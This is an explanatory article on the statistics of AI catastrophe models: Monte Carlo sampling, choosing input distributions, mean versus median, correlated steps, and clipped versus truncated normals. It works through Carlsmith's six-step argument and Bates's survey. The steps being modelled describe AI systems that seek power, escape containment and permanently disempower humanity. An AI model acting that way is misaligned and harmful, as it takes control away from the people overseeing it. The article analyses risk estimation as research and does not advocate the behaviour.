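# Choosing distributions for uncertain probabilities in AI catastrophe models

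## What it means for a model to be unsure of a probability

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause extreme harm, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of these models break the catastrophe into a chain of steps, assign each step a probability given that the earlier steps happened, and multiply these step probabilities together.

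Nobody knows these probabilities well, partly because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that outside researchers often lack access to the systems, and that developers train AI models on data instead of designing them part by part, so even the developers don't fully understand how they work. Modellers often respond by replacing the single number with a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible values of a probability. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, running the risk model thousands of times with values drawn from that distribution. The choice of distribution can change the result a good deal, sometimes for reasons unrelated to what anyone believes about AI.

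### A six-step argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the worry about AI systems seizing power into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern what the table calls "advanced systems", which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve.

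| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 13.5% |
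| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. This works only because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The 65% for trillion-dollar damage, for example, applies to futures in which advanced systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong and safe versions are much harder to make. Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to imagine such a future, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. Adding steps can also lower the product, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. As a partial check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

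The product is a lower bound even for this type of catastrophe, because it could happen without all six claims being true. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for that, and in May 2022 attached a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The original figures came with heavy caveats, and using low-end and high-end values for the steps gave answers from about 1% to about 40%.

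### How a Monte Carlo run works

A range of 1% to 40% gives the extremes and no idea of how much weight the values in between deserve. A Monte Carlo simulation supplies the weights, in five operations:

1. Give each of the six steps a distribution in place of its single number.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution. A first run might produce 71%, 84%, 27%, 58%, 49% and 93%.
3. Multiply the six values. Here the product is 4.3%.
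4. Store the product and draw again. A second run might produce 55%, 77%, 22%, 60%, 31% and 97%, with a product of 1.7%.
5. After several thousand runs, summarise the stored products.

Carlsmith tried a rough version of this and found that it narrowed the 1–40% range a bit. Narrowing is expected if the draws are independent, because the chance that all six land in the lowest tenth of their distributions is then one in a million, and extreme products almost never occur. But independence is a strong assumption, since someone who is too pessimistic about controlling AI at one step is probably too pessimistic at the next. Carlsmith noted that the sampling failed to capture some correlations.

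A few statistical terms are needed to describe the input distributions and the resulting products. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the examples use a step probability equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 60%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Density | The height of the distribution's curve; the area under a stretch of the curve is the probability of that stretch | The height is 2.5, so the stretch from 0.3 to 0.4 has probability 0.1 × 2.5 = 25% |
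| Mean | The average, with each value weighted by its probability | For five stored products of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 14%, the mean is 5% |
| Median | The middle value, with half the probability on each side | For the same five products, the median is 3% |
| Percentile | The value below which a stated percentage of the distribution lies | The 5th percentile is 22% and the 95th is 58%, so the 90% interval runs from 22% to 58% |
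| Standard deviation | The square root of the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread | 11.5 percentage points |
| Odds | p/(1−p) for a probability p | A probability of 80% has odds of 4 |
| Logit | The natural logarithm of the odds | A probability of 80% has a logit of 1.39, and 50% has a logit of 0 |

The mean and median of a product can lie far apart, and analysts have disagreed over which of them to report as the risk.

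### Simulating the event as well

Each run of the five operations produces a probability of catastrophe, without simulating whether the catastrophe happens. The results vary between runs only because the inputs are uncertain. Risk analysts call this uncertainty epistemic, as distinct from aleatory uncertainty, which is the randomness that would remain if every input were known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its models draw one value for every parameter and calculate the rest deterministically, so all the randomness reflects uncertainty about the parameters.

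A modeller could also simulate whether a catastrophe happens in each run. In the run that ended at 4.3%, the computer would record a catastrophe with probability 4.3%, and otherwise record none. Storing only these outcomes loses information about how unsure the modeller is of the probability. Suppose one modeller is certain that the risk is 5%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. After 10,000 runs, both will have counted roughly 500 catastrophes, so a reader couldn't tell from the counts which modeller was unsure.

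A two-level simulation keeps both kinds of uncertainty by nesting one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a set of parameters, the inner loop simulates chance outcomes many times with those parameters fixed, and the process repeats. *Priority Control of Agricultural and Traffic Sources of Soil Heavy Metals* (2025), a study of pollution around a reservoir, used 200 outer draws with 10,000 inner runs each. This produced 200 probability curves, one for each set of parameters. *Hierarchical Second-Order Monte Carlo Simulation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied the method to the cancer risk to schoolchildren from polluted air. Its inner loop gave a 95th percentile of lifetime risk that averaged 2.5 in a million. Its outer loop gave a 95% interval for that percentile of 0.9 to 5.7 in a million, which shows how uncertain the analysts were about it.

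For a single yes-or-no event, the inner loop adds almost nothing. Ten thousand tosses of the 4.3% coin would return 4.3%, give or take 0.2 points, and the multiplication already gave that figure exactly. The inner loop matters when outcomes vary in number or size, as losses from cyberattacks do. Murray and colleagues list the two-level method as an extension they left out for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values, not the full distribution of outcomes, so the models probably understate the total risk when a few enormous losses account for most of the harm.

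### What the spread can stand for

Suppose a modeller gives a step a distribution centred on 40%. The same curve can mean at least three different things.

A distribution over a probability can express uncertainty about a real frequency. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, uses the example of a die that someone may have loaded. Each possible loading fixes six long-run frequencies, one per face, and the second-order distribution represents how strongly an observer believes in each loading. Enough throws would reveal the true frequencies. Machine-learning researchers often think of uncertainty this way. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), one of the candidate probabilities is the unknown ground truth, and a more concentrated distribution means more certainty about it. This interpretation suits parts of AI risk modelling well. Murray and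 colleagues put the chance that ransomware attackers get their code to run on a small company's machines at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. Attacks on small companies are frequent, so a success rate exists and better incident data would narrow the range.

The spread can also represent disagreement among experts. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers for their own probabilities for the six steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that rebuilds the argument as a Monte Carlo model, fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each step and carries it through the model. In one version, about 10% of the resulting distribution lies above a 17% risk of catastrophe, and about 5% lies above 27%. Those percentages are shares of expert opinion, so they depend on whom the funder asked. A panel of like-minded people would produce a narrow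 distribution however little its members knew. Selection is a worry here because Carlsmith remarked that the people he discussed these issues with most were heavily selected for being concerned about them.

The remaining possibility is that the spread shows how far one person's belief might move. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, takes this idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti and explains it with two coins, one ordinary and one from the basement of a crooked gambler. An observer might give each a 50% chance of heads, yet feel much less sure about the gambler's coin because it might plausibly be loaded. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that he loaded it to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that he loaded it to land heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads then has a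 distribution over 40%, 50% and 60%, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. For the ordinary coin, loading is so unlikely that almost all of the distribution is at 50%. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) puts the idea into modern notation, treating the uncertain probability of an event as its expected value conditional on a chosen set of contingencies.

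### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Carlsmith's steps are one-off claims about a single stretch of history. There is no series of comparable worlds in which to count how often safe AI turned out to be much harder to build, so the loaded die is a poor analogy. Opinions do vary, but their spread describes a panel of people. The best reading is that the distribution describes how a modeller's belief might change. For the 40% step, a modeller might think it an even bet whether alignment methods will keep working as systems grow more capable, and might expect to assign the step a probability of 20% if they do and 60% if they do not. These invented numbers illustrate what a wide distribution would mean.

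The two possible future beliefs must average to the present belief, 40%. Kyburg points out that anyone whose stated probability differs from the mean of their second-order distribution is open to exploitation. A person who says 40% while holding a distribution with a mean of 30% has two prices for the same bet, so an opponent can buy it from them at the lower price, sell it to them at the higher and profit whatever happens.

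An old objection to putting a distribution on a probability is that a degree of belief has no hidden true value to be uncertain about. Pearl argues that a person has only one state of belief in a claim at any given time, so it is unclear what a belief about that belief would measure. Observation cannot settle the matter either, because once the event happens or fails to happen, its probability is one or zero. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concedes the point about its own inputs, which summarise the user's knowledge and do not estimate a quantity in the world. Taken literally, a distribution over one's own belief would mean not knowing what one believes. That does happen, as when Carlsmith reported a central estimate that varied between 1% and 10% with mood and with which considerations were salient, but it is hardly what modellers hope to capture.

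The objection succeeds against the idea of a hidden number. It is weaker against the idea of a belief that might change, which requires only possible discoveries and the beliefs that would follow from them. It does limit the uses of the spread. On a single bet, as Pearl notes, only the mean matters, so someone forced to bet on the gambler's coin should treat it as fair. The spread begins to matter when the event can repeat, which an existential catastrophe cannot. For example, the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for a coin known to be fair and 25.2% for the gambler's coin, and the extra 0.2 points are the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

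Spread still matters to someone who can learn more before acting. In an example Pearl takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, a specialist gives a new patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer. The specialist may reasonably ask many questions first, then order an invasive examination even though the probability is still 10%, because further questions would no longer change it much. Pearl adds that the initial 10% is no more secure if the patient refuses to answer, since the spread comes from the range of conditions the patient might have. Similarly, a step in an AI catastrophe model can deserve a wide distribution even if the decisive evidence would come too late to use.

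The right width is harder to say, because it depends on which discoveries the modeller counts. Suppose a hidden bell rings if and only if the coin lands heads. Learning whether it rang would move the probability of heads to one or zero, so a modeller who counted the bell would have to put all the weight at those two extremes. Pearl excludes such consequences of the event and counts only its causes and rival explanations of the evidence already in hand. This rule is sensible, but much still depends on who lists the causes. The European Food Safety Authority has built this dependence into its official method. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) describes uncertainty as "personal and temporal", meaning that it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time and has no single true version. Some analysts go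 further and prefer bounds to any single distribution.

A modeller can check a distribution for one of Carlsmith's steps against the judgement it is supposed to express, but not against the step's true probability. If the modeller judges the probability to be 40%, the distribution should have a mean of 40%. Software that shifts the mean to 37% has changed the estimate without any new evidence about AI.

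## Which features of a distribution change the model's answer

If a catastrophe can happen only once, and the modeller's uncertainty about each step is independent of the rest, then its probability depends only on the means of the input distributions, not their shapes. A simulation will still produce a wide spread of results, and an analyst who summarises them by the median or another average instead of the mean can get an answer that is far from correct. In 2022, summarising results this way changed an estimate of AI risk from 18.7% to 1.6%.

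### The mean of a product

Suppose a model has two steps, and the modeller thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, so each probability has a mean of 40%. If learning one probability would give no information about the other, the four combinations are equally likely, and their products are 4%, 12%, 12% and 36%. The mean of these products is 16%, which is 40% × 40%.

The general rule, writing E[x] for the mean of x, is:

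E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (x − E[x])(y − E[y]). It is positive when x and y tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y], which is the same rule rearranged. To add a third independent step, the modeller can treat xy as a single quantity and apply the rule again, repeating this up to the sixth step.

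The mean of the product is also the probability of the catastrophe. In the example, each of the four products has a one-in-four chance of being the true one, so each adds a quarter of its value to the total probability, which is 1% + 3% + 3% + 9%, or 16%. Any other pair of independent distributions with means of 40% would also give 16%, whether they were narrow, flat or lopsided. A modeller who wants only this number can skip the simulation and multiply the means.

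Deng (2018) notes that in nuclear engineering, a calculation using mean inputs usually comes out close to the mean of a full simulation. The main exception is state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when several inputs rest on the same uncertain evidence, such as one estimated failure rate for two identical valves.

The median doesn't follow the rule. In the two-step example it is 12%, well below the mean, and the gap grows with each added step. A step with a mean of 40% could be 4%, which would divide the product by ten, but it can't exceed 100%, which would multiply the product by only 2.5. Most runs therefore give low products, and a few high ones raise the mean.

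### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this lopsidedness means AI is probably less dangerous than most people worried about it believe. The essay was a 2022 entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Bates adapted Carlsmith's six steps to the contest question and surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

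| Step, given AGI and the earlier steps | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
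| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The third step is there because the contest asked about AI that escapes human control, which excludes deliberate misuse. The averages are geometric means of odds. To calculate each one, Bates converted the n answers to odds, multiplied the odds together, took the nth root and converted the result back to a probability.

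Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step, so a single forecast could combine the views of six people. Slightly more than half of the forecasts were below 3%, which the Future Fund had said would be a major change to its view. About 5% of them were at 50% or higher. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000, which was 1.6%, as the headline result.

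According to the essay, high and low draws don't cancel out. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% bring the product down to about 1%, and even a final draw of 100% leaves it there. This explains well why most synthetic forecasts are low, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, because the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%. When a reader asked Bates to skip the simulation and multiply the arithmetic means of the survey answers, the result was 9.74%, as expected from the product rule.

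The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came entirely from changing the type of average. Replacing the geometric mean of odds for each step with the arithmetic mean lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives a higher average for steps with many near-certain answers, because on the odds scale an answer of 99% (odds of 99) fully offsets an answer of 1% (odds of 1/99). Applying the geometric mean of odds to the finished products of the step probabilities then lowered the estimate to 1.6%, because many of these products are close to zero and almost none are close to one.

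Readers disputed the headline figure of 1.6% in the comments under the essay. One pointed out that 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35%, which alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35), so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. Another imagined a bet on two coins that pays only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with an even chance of each. The probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

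The headline estimate was also sensitive to extreme answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%. Bates had already replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, partly because a single 0% would have made the geometric mean zero.

Bates conceded that the choice of average was open to argument and said that the main point was the shape of the distribution. But when averaging over possible values of a probability, only the arithmetic mean gives the probability of the event. The geometric mean of odds has serious defenders for the different task of combining several people's forecasts of one event.

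### Why the same method works for aliens

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars, nobody had seen signs of alien civilisations. Researchers often estimate how many there should be with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Most researchers use a single number for each factor.

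A toy example in the paper shows how replacing uncertain factors with their midpoints can change the answer. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

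The product rule still holds here, and the expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions. But in the random version, a few very crowded galaxies account for most of that average, and the median is only about nine.

For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues drew a value for each factor at random from estimates in the scientific literature, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Bates copied this procedure. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, yet 30% of the distribution lay below one. Someone who took the whole literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised to find the galaxy empty.

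*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, explains why the argument succeeds for aliens and fails for AI. Whether the galaxy is empty depends on how much of the distribution lies below about one civilisation, and wider inputs change that by moving the lower percentiles down. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a mean, which wider inputs leave unchanged.

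### What widening the inputs does

The same project tested the effect by giving each of Carlsmith's six probabilities a distribution with that probability as its median, then widening all six by equal amounts on the logit scale. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% at the widest setting on the project's chart, and even the 75th percentile eventually fell. The mean stayed almost flat because a longer upper tail made up for the falling median. The lower median doesn't mean the world is safer, since only the uncertainty about the probabilities changed.

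It wasn't perfectly flat, and the small decline came from the software. The model held each step's median fixed as it widened the distribution, which usually moves the mean when values must lie between 0 and 1. As a simplified example, suppose the true value is equally likely to lie a fixed distance above or below the starting point on the logit scale.

| Starting probability | One logit unit either way | Mean | Two logit units either way | Mean |
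|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% or 92% | 76% | 35% or 97% | 66% |
| 40% | 20% or 64% | 42% | 8% or 83% | 46% |

A probability of 80% has only 20 points of room above it and 80 below, so equal steps up and down on the logit scale lower it much more than they raise it. From 40%, equal steps raise the probability more than they lower it. In both cases the mean moves towards 50%.

Across Carlsmith's six steps, these drifts partly cancel. The product of the means falls from 5.1% to 4.8% with a spread of one logit unit, and to 3.8% with a spread of two. The project judged the effect too small to see on its chart, but a spread of two units lowers the estimate by about a quarter. Holding the mean fixed while widening the distribution prevents this drop.

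### Steps to catastrophe or steps to safety

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning catastrophe requires every step to happen. Other writers treat catastrophe as the default, which humanity escapes only if several things go right. Risk is then disjunctive, since any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe.

Wider input distributions lower the median risk in a conjunctive model, where every step must happen for catastrophe, and raise it in a disjunctive model, where every step must happen for safety. In the earlier example, each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 60%. If both must happen for catastrophe, the median risk is 12% and the mean is 16%. If both must happen for safety, the median chance of safety is 12%, so the median risk is 88%, and the mean risk is 84%. Uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged in both models, but the median makes it look reassuring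 in the first and alarming in the second.

The choice of framing matters a great deal, as the gap between 16% and 84% shows, and it reflects a disagreement about the world. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports the view of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that many groups are working on advanced AI, that any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this would take a long run of successes. Others think humanity can muddle through, as it has with earlier dangers, without meeting any fixed list of conditions. Participants in a workshop on the model thought that Carlsmith's structure leans towards optimism, but warned against simply replacing it with one that leans towards pessimism.

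Survey answers can distort a model that multiplies probabilities. One commenter on Bates's essay argued that many people give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. Six such answers multiply to about 2%, which is the risk if catastrophe requires all six steps, but the risk would be about 98% if safety required all six.

### When the steps rise and fall together

The calculations so far assume zero covariance between the steps' probabilities. Suppose instead that all six steps share one unknown probability p, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of p⁶ over that range, ∫₀¹ p⁶ dp = 1/7, or 14.3%. If each step's probability is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability of catastrophe is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

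| Six steps, each with a mean of 50% | Mean product | Median product |
|---|---|---|
| Every step known to be exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Independent draws from 0 to 1 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| One shared draw from 0 to 1 | 14.3% | 1.6% |

When the steps share one uncertain probability, the shape of its distribution also matters. If that probability were equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean would be 50%, and so would the probability of catastrophe. Depending on the shape, a mean of 50% for each step can give any probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 50%.

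A careful modeller could reach 14.3% without a simulation. The first step has a probability of 1/2. If it happens, that is evidence that the shared probability is high, so the second step's probability rises to 2/3. The probabilities of the later steps rise to 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, and the six fractions multiply to exactly 1/7. Multiplying the inputs therefore gives the right answer if each one is a conditional probability that already includes the evidence from earlier steps. Adding a positive correlation would then count the same evidence twice. A modeller can go wrong by judging each step on its own, writing down 50% six times and drawing the values independently.

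Bates's survey shows how much correlation between a person's answers can matter. Mixing answers from different people removes any tendency for one person to be pessimistic or optimistic about every step. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean of the products rose from about 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. A few missing answers make the comparison inexact, but the direction is what the covariance term predicts. Bates considered the correlations modest and thought the main argument would hold despite them, but they nearly double the arithmetic mean.

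A commenter gave a more extreme example with two invented experts. One gives every step 10%, for an overall risk of one in a million, and the other gives every step 99%, for an overall risk of 94%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. Choosing between them at random for each step instead gives 2.6%, because nearly all the resulting forecasts contain at least one 10%. Choosing this way makes sense only if an expert who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next.

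Dependence can also lower the answer. Bates mentions that the first AGI might be a detailed simulation of a human brain. In that case, AGI might arrive sooner and be easier to align. Evidence for that route would raise the probability of one of Carlsmith's steps and lower that of another, so the two probabilities would have a negative covariance.

Models of safety measures can have the opposite problem. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines an argument in which several layers of protection must all fail before AI destroys humanity. It warns that when one layer's failure brings down another, a model with four layers may have only two independent ones. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 10,000 with four independent layers and 1 in 100 with two.

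Modellers who want to include dependence can borrow tools from finance and engineering. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends copulas, which are functions that join several distributions without altering any of them individually. A simulation draws a set of linked percentiles from the copula and looks up each one in the matching step's distribution. If the first step lands at its 90th percentile, the second will probably land high as well. The choice of copula determines how strong the link is and whether it gets stronger at the extremes.

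Perrier suggests Markov chains for processes that move between distinct conditions. In a Markov chain, the chance of entering a given condition next depends only on the present one. For instance, replacing people with AI in a warehouse might make minor failures rarer but allow the warehouse to go directly from normal operation to a major failure.

*Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* shows that varying a single correlation from −1 to +1 can miss some possible results, because variables can depend on each other in ways that a correlation doesn't capture. For example, three steps might each be equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 60%, with no correlation between any two of them. Even then, the mean product depends on how the three vary together. It is 6.4% if they are independent, 7.2% if the number of steps at 60% is always odd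 (one or three), and 5.6% if it is always even (zero or two).

### Running the same risk many times

Shape also matters when the same danger recurs. If a system has a known probability p of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through n years is (1−p)ⁿ. When p is uncertain, a modeller averages this over the distribution, and the chance of at least one catastrophe becomes:

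1 − E[(1−p)ⁿ]

A risk known to be 1% a year and a risk equally likely to be 0% or 2% a year both give a 1% chance of catastrophe in a single year. Over 100 years, the known risk gives a 63% chance of catastrophe and the uncertain one gives 43%. The uncertain risk can never give more than a 50% chance over any period, because there is a 50% chance that the annual risk is zero.

Spread in p lowers the cumulative risk here, whereas it raised the risk in the six-step model with a shared probability. Jensen's inequality explains both results. When a curve bends upwards, averaging it over an uncertain p gives at least as large a value as evaluating it at the mean of p. The chance that all six steps happen, p⁶, and the chance of surviving, (1−p)ⁿ, both bend upwards, so spread makes catastrophe more likely in the six-step model and survival more likely here.

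The effect depends on the same unknown p applying every year. If p were drawn independently each year, the chance of surviving n years would be (1−E[p])ⁿ, and only the mean would matter. The toy galaxy is an extreme case of this effect because 100 billion stars share one unknown p, so uncertainty about p could raise the chance of emptiness from practically zero to 21%.

Whether the formula suits AI depends on what the model describes. Carlsmith's argument counts as a single exposure. Bates concedes that the survey model treats AGI as if only one system will ever matter, although surviving the first might not guarantee surviving the next. A model of successive AI systems would need the formula, or something more elaborate if each system is more capable than the last.

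### Thresholds, percentiles and further research

Some questions are about the distribution itself. A regulator might ask how likely the risk is to exceed 3%, or an insurer might want to know what level losses will stay below with 99% confidence. Perrier describes two standard measures from finance. Value at risk is a percentile of the losses, such as the 99th. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that percentile, so it also reflects how bad the worst outcomes are. Two distributions with the same mean can differ widely on both measures.

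Reporting the mean doesn't settle such questions, partly because the mean can be at an unexpectedly high percentile, as Deng points out. If the probabilities of six steps are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, their product has a mean of 1.6%. That is at about the 76th percentile, so about three-quarters of runs fall below it.

Spread also matters for research, and Bates's case is strongest here. In reply to a critic, Bates described a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire, and the rest have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, about 18% of the houses must have the bad wiring.

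To see what the builder's information is worth, suppose a fire destroys the whole value of the house, and selling it straight away loses 20% of that value. Without knowing who did the wiring, the owner should stay for the year and accept an average loss of 10%. An owner who could find out would sell only if the wiring was bad, which would cut the average loss to about 4.5%. The information is worth up to about 5.5% of the value of the house. If every house had the same 10% risk, the information would be worth nothing.

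Bates applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that research should focus on whether humanity could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. The containment step did most to separate the low-risk forecasts from the high-risk ones, and experts and other respondents also disagreed most about it.

A commenter objected that a 10% risk could mean an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. These distributions all have the same mean, but they imply very different values for research, and the right one depends on what investigators could find out. Bates's respondents gave only single numbers, so the spread in the survey shows how far they disagreed about containment, which is weak evidence of how much any of them would learn by studying it.

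## Normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1

When the steps of a risk model are independent, the estimated risk depends only on the means of the input distributions, so software that shifts a mean changes the estimate. This happens easily with the normal distribution, or bell curve, because some draws can fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose a modeller enters six independent steps, each with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The estimated risk should be the product of the means, 26.2%. One common way of handling the impossible draws gives 23.1%, and another gives 16.8%.

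### Why modellers use it and where it fails

People often describe an uncertain quantity as a best guess plus or minus some amount, and a normal distribution needs only those two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Some tools accept a range instead. In Squigglepy, a Python package for estimation under uncertainty, `norm(1, 3)` creates a normal distribution with a 90% interval from 1 to 3.

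Cutting off a normal distribution at 0 and 1 works well for probabilities near the middle of the range. If a step's probability has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, both bounds are five standard deviations away, and fewer than one draw in a million falls outside them before the cutoff. With a mean of 10% and the same standard deviation, 15.9% of draws are negative before the cutoff.

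The underlying problem is that a normal distribution is symmetric. Someone whose best guess is 5% may think 20% is possible, but a normal distribution centred on 5% gives the same weight to −10%, which is impossible. Entering a range instead doesn't fix this. A normal distribution with a 90% interval from 1% to 30% puts 5% of the draws below 1%, and nearly four-fifths of those are below 0. It also makes 15.5% the most likely value, which may be well above the modeller's best guess.

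### Clipping and truncation

There are two standard ways to force a normal distribution into the range from 0 to 1. Clipping moves each impossible draw to the nearest bound:

1. Draw x from the normal distribution.
2. If x is below 0, record 0. If it is above 1, record 1. Otherwise record x.

Truncation throws impossible draws away:

1. Draw x from the normal distribution.
2. If x is between 0 and 1, record it. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

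Suppose the first three draws for the 10% step are 14%, −5% and 8%. Clipping changes the −5% to 0%, while truncation replaces it with a new draw, which might be 17%.

*Truncated distributions vs clipped distributions* (Cook) describes a clipped distribution as a mixture of a continuous part and two point masses, which are lumps of probability at exactly the lower and upper bounds. A truncated normal has no such lumps. Its curve is the part of the original curve between the bounds, scaled up so that the area under it is 1.

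The formulas for the two means use the distance from μ to each bound in standard deviations, c = (0 − μ)/σ and d = (1 − μ)/σ. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below z, and φ(z) is the height of its curve at z.

Clipped mean = μ[Φ(d) − Φ(c)] + σ[φ(c) − φ(d)] + [1 − Φ(d)]

Truncated mean = μ + σ[φ(c) − φ(d)] / [Φ(d) − Φ(c)]

The last term in the clipped formula comes from the draws set to 1, and the draws set to 0 add nothing to the mean. For the 10% step, c is −1 and d is 9, so the upper bound has almost no effect. The clipped mean is 0.10 × 0.841 + 0.10 × 0.242 = 0.108, and the truncated mean is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.242/0.841 = 0.129.

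| A step entered as 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 90% interval | Draws at exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, left uncut | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 10.0% | −6.4% to 26.4% | None |
| Clipped normal | 10.8% | 8.7 points | 10.0% | 0% to 26.4% | 15.9% |
| Truncated normal | 12.9% | 7.9 points | 12.0% | 1.6% to 27.3% | None |

Truncation moves the mean further than clipping does because clipping sets each negative draw to 0, while truncation replaces it with a value between 0 and 1, which averages 12.9%.

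A modeller who kept the impossible values would still get the right mean. The mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means, even when some of the numbers are negative, so six uncut normals with means of 80% have a mean product of 26.2%. But the individual runs would make no sense, and neither would the lower percentiles when the steps are near 0. The advantage also disappears if the modeller simulates the events themselves. A program usually does this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recording the event if that number is below the event's probability, p. When p is negative the event never happens, and when p is above 1 it always does, which has the same effect as clipping the distribution at 0 and 1.

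### What the software does

The two methods can give quite different answers, and a function's name doesn't reliably indicate which one it uses. In Squigglepy, `lclip` and `rclip` move impossible draws to the bounds. Squiggle, the language on which Squigglepy is modelled, has a `truncate` function that discards impossible values when it stores a distribution as a set of samples. Translating the six-step model from Squiggle into Python with `lclip` and `rclip` in place of `truncate` would raise the estimate from 16.8% to 23.1% with the same inputs.

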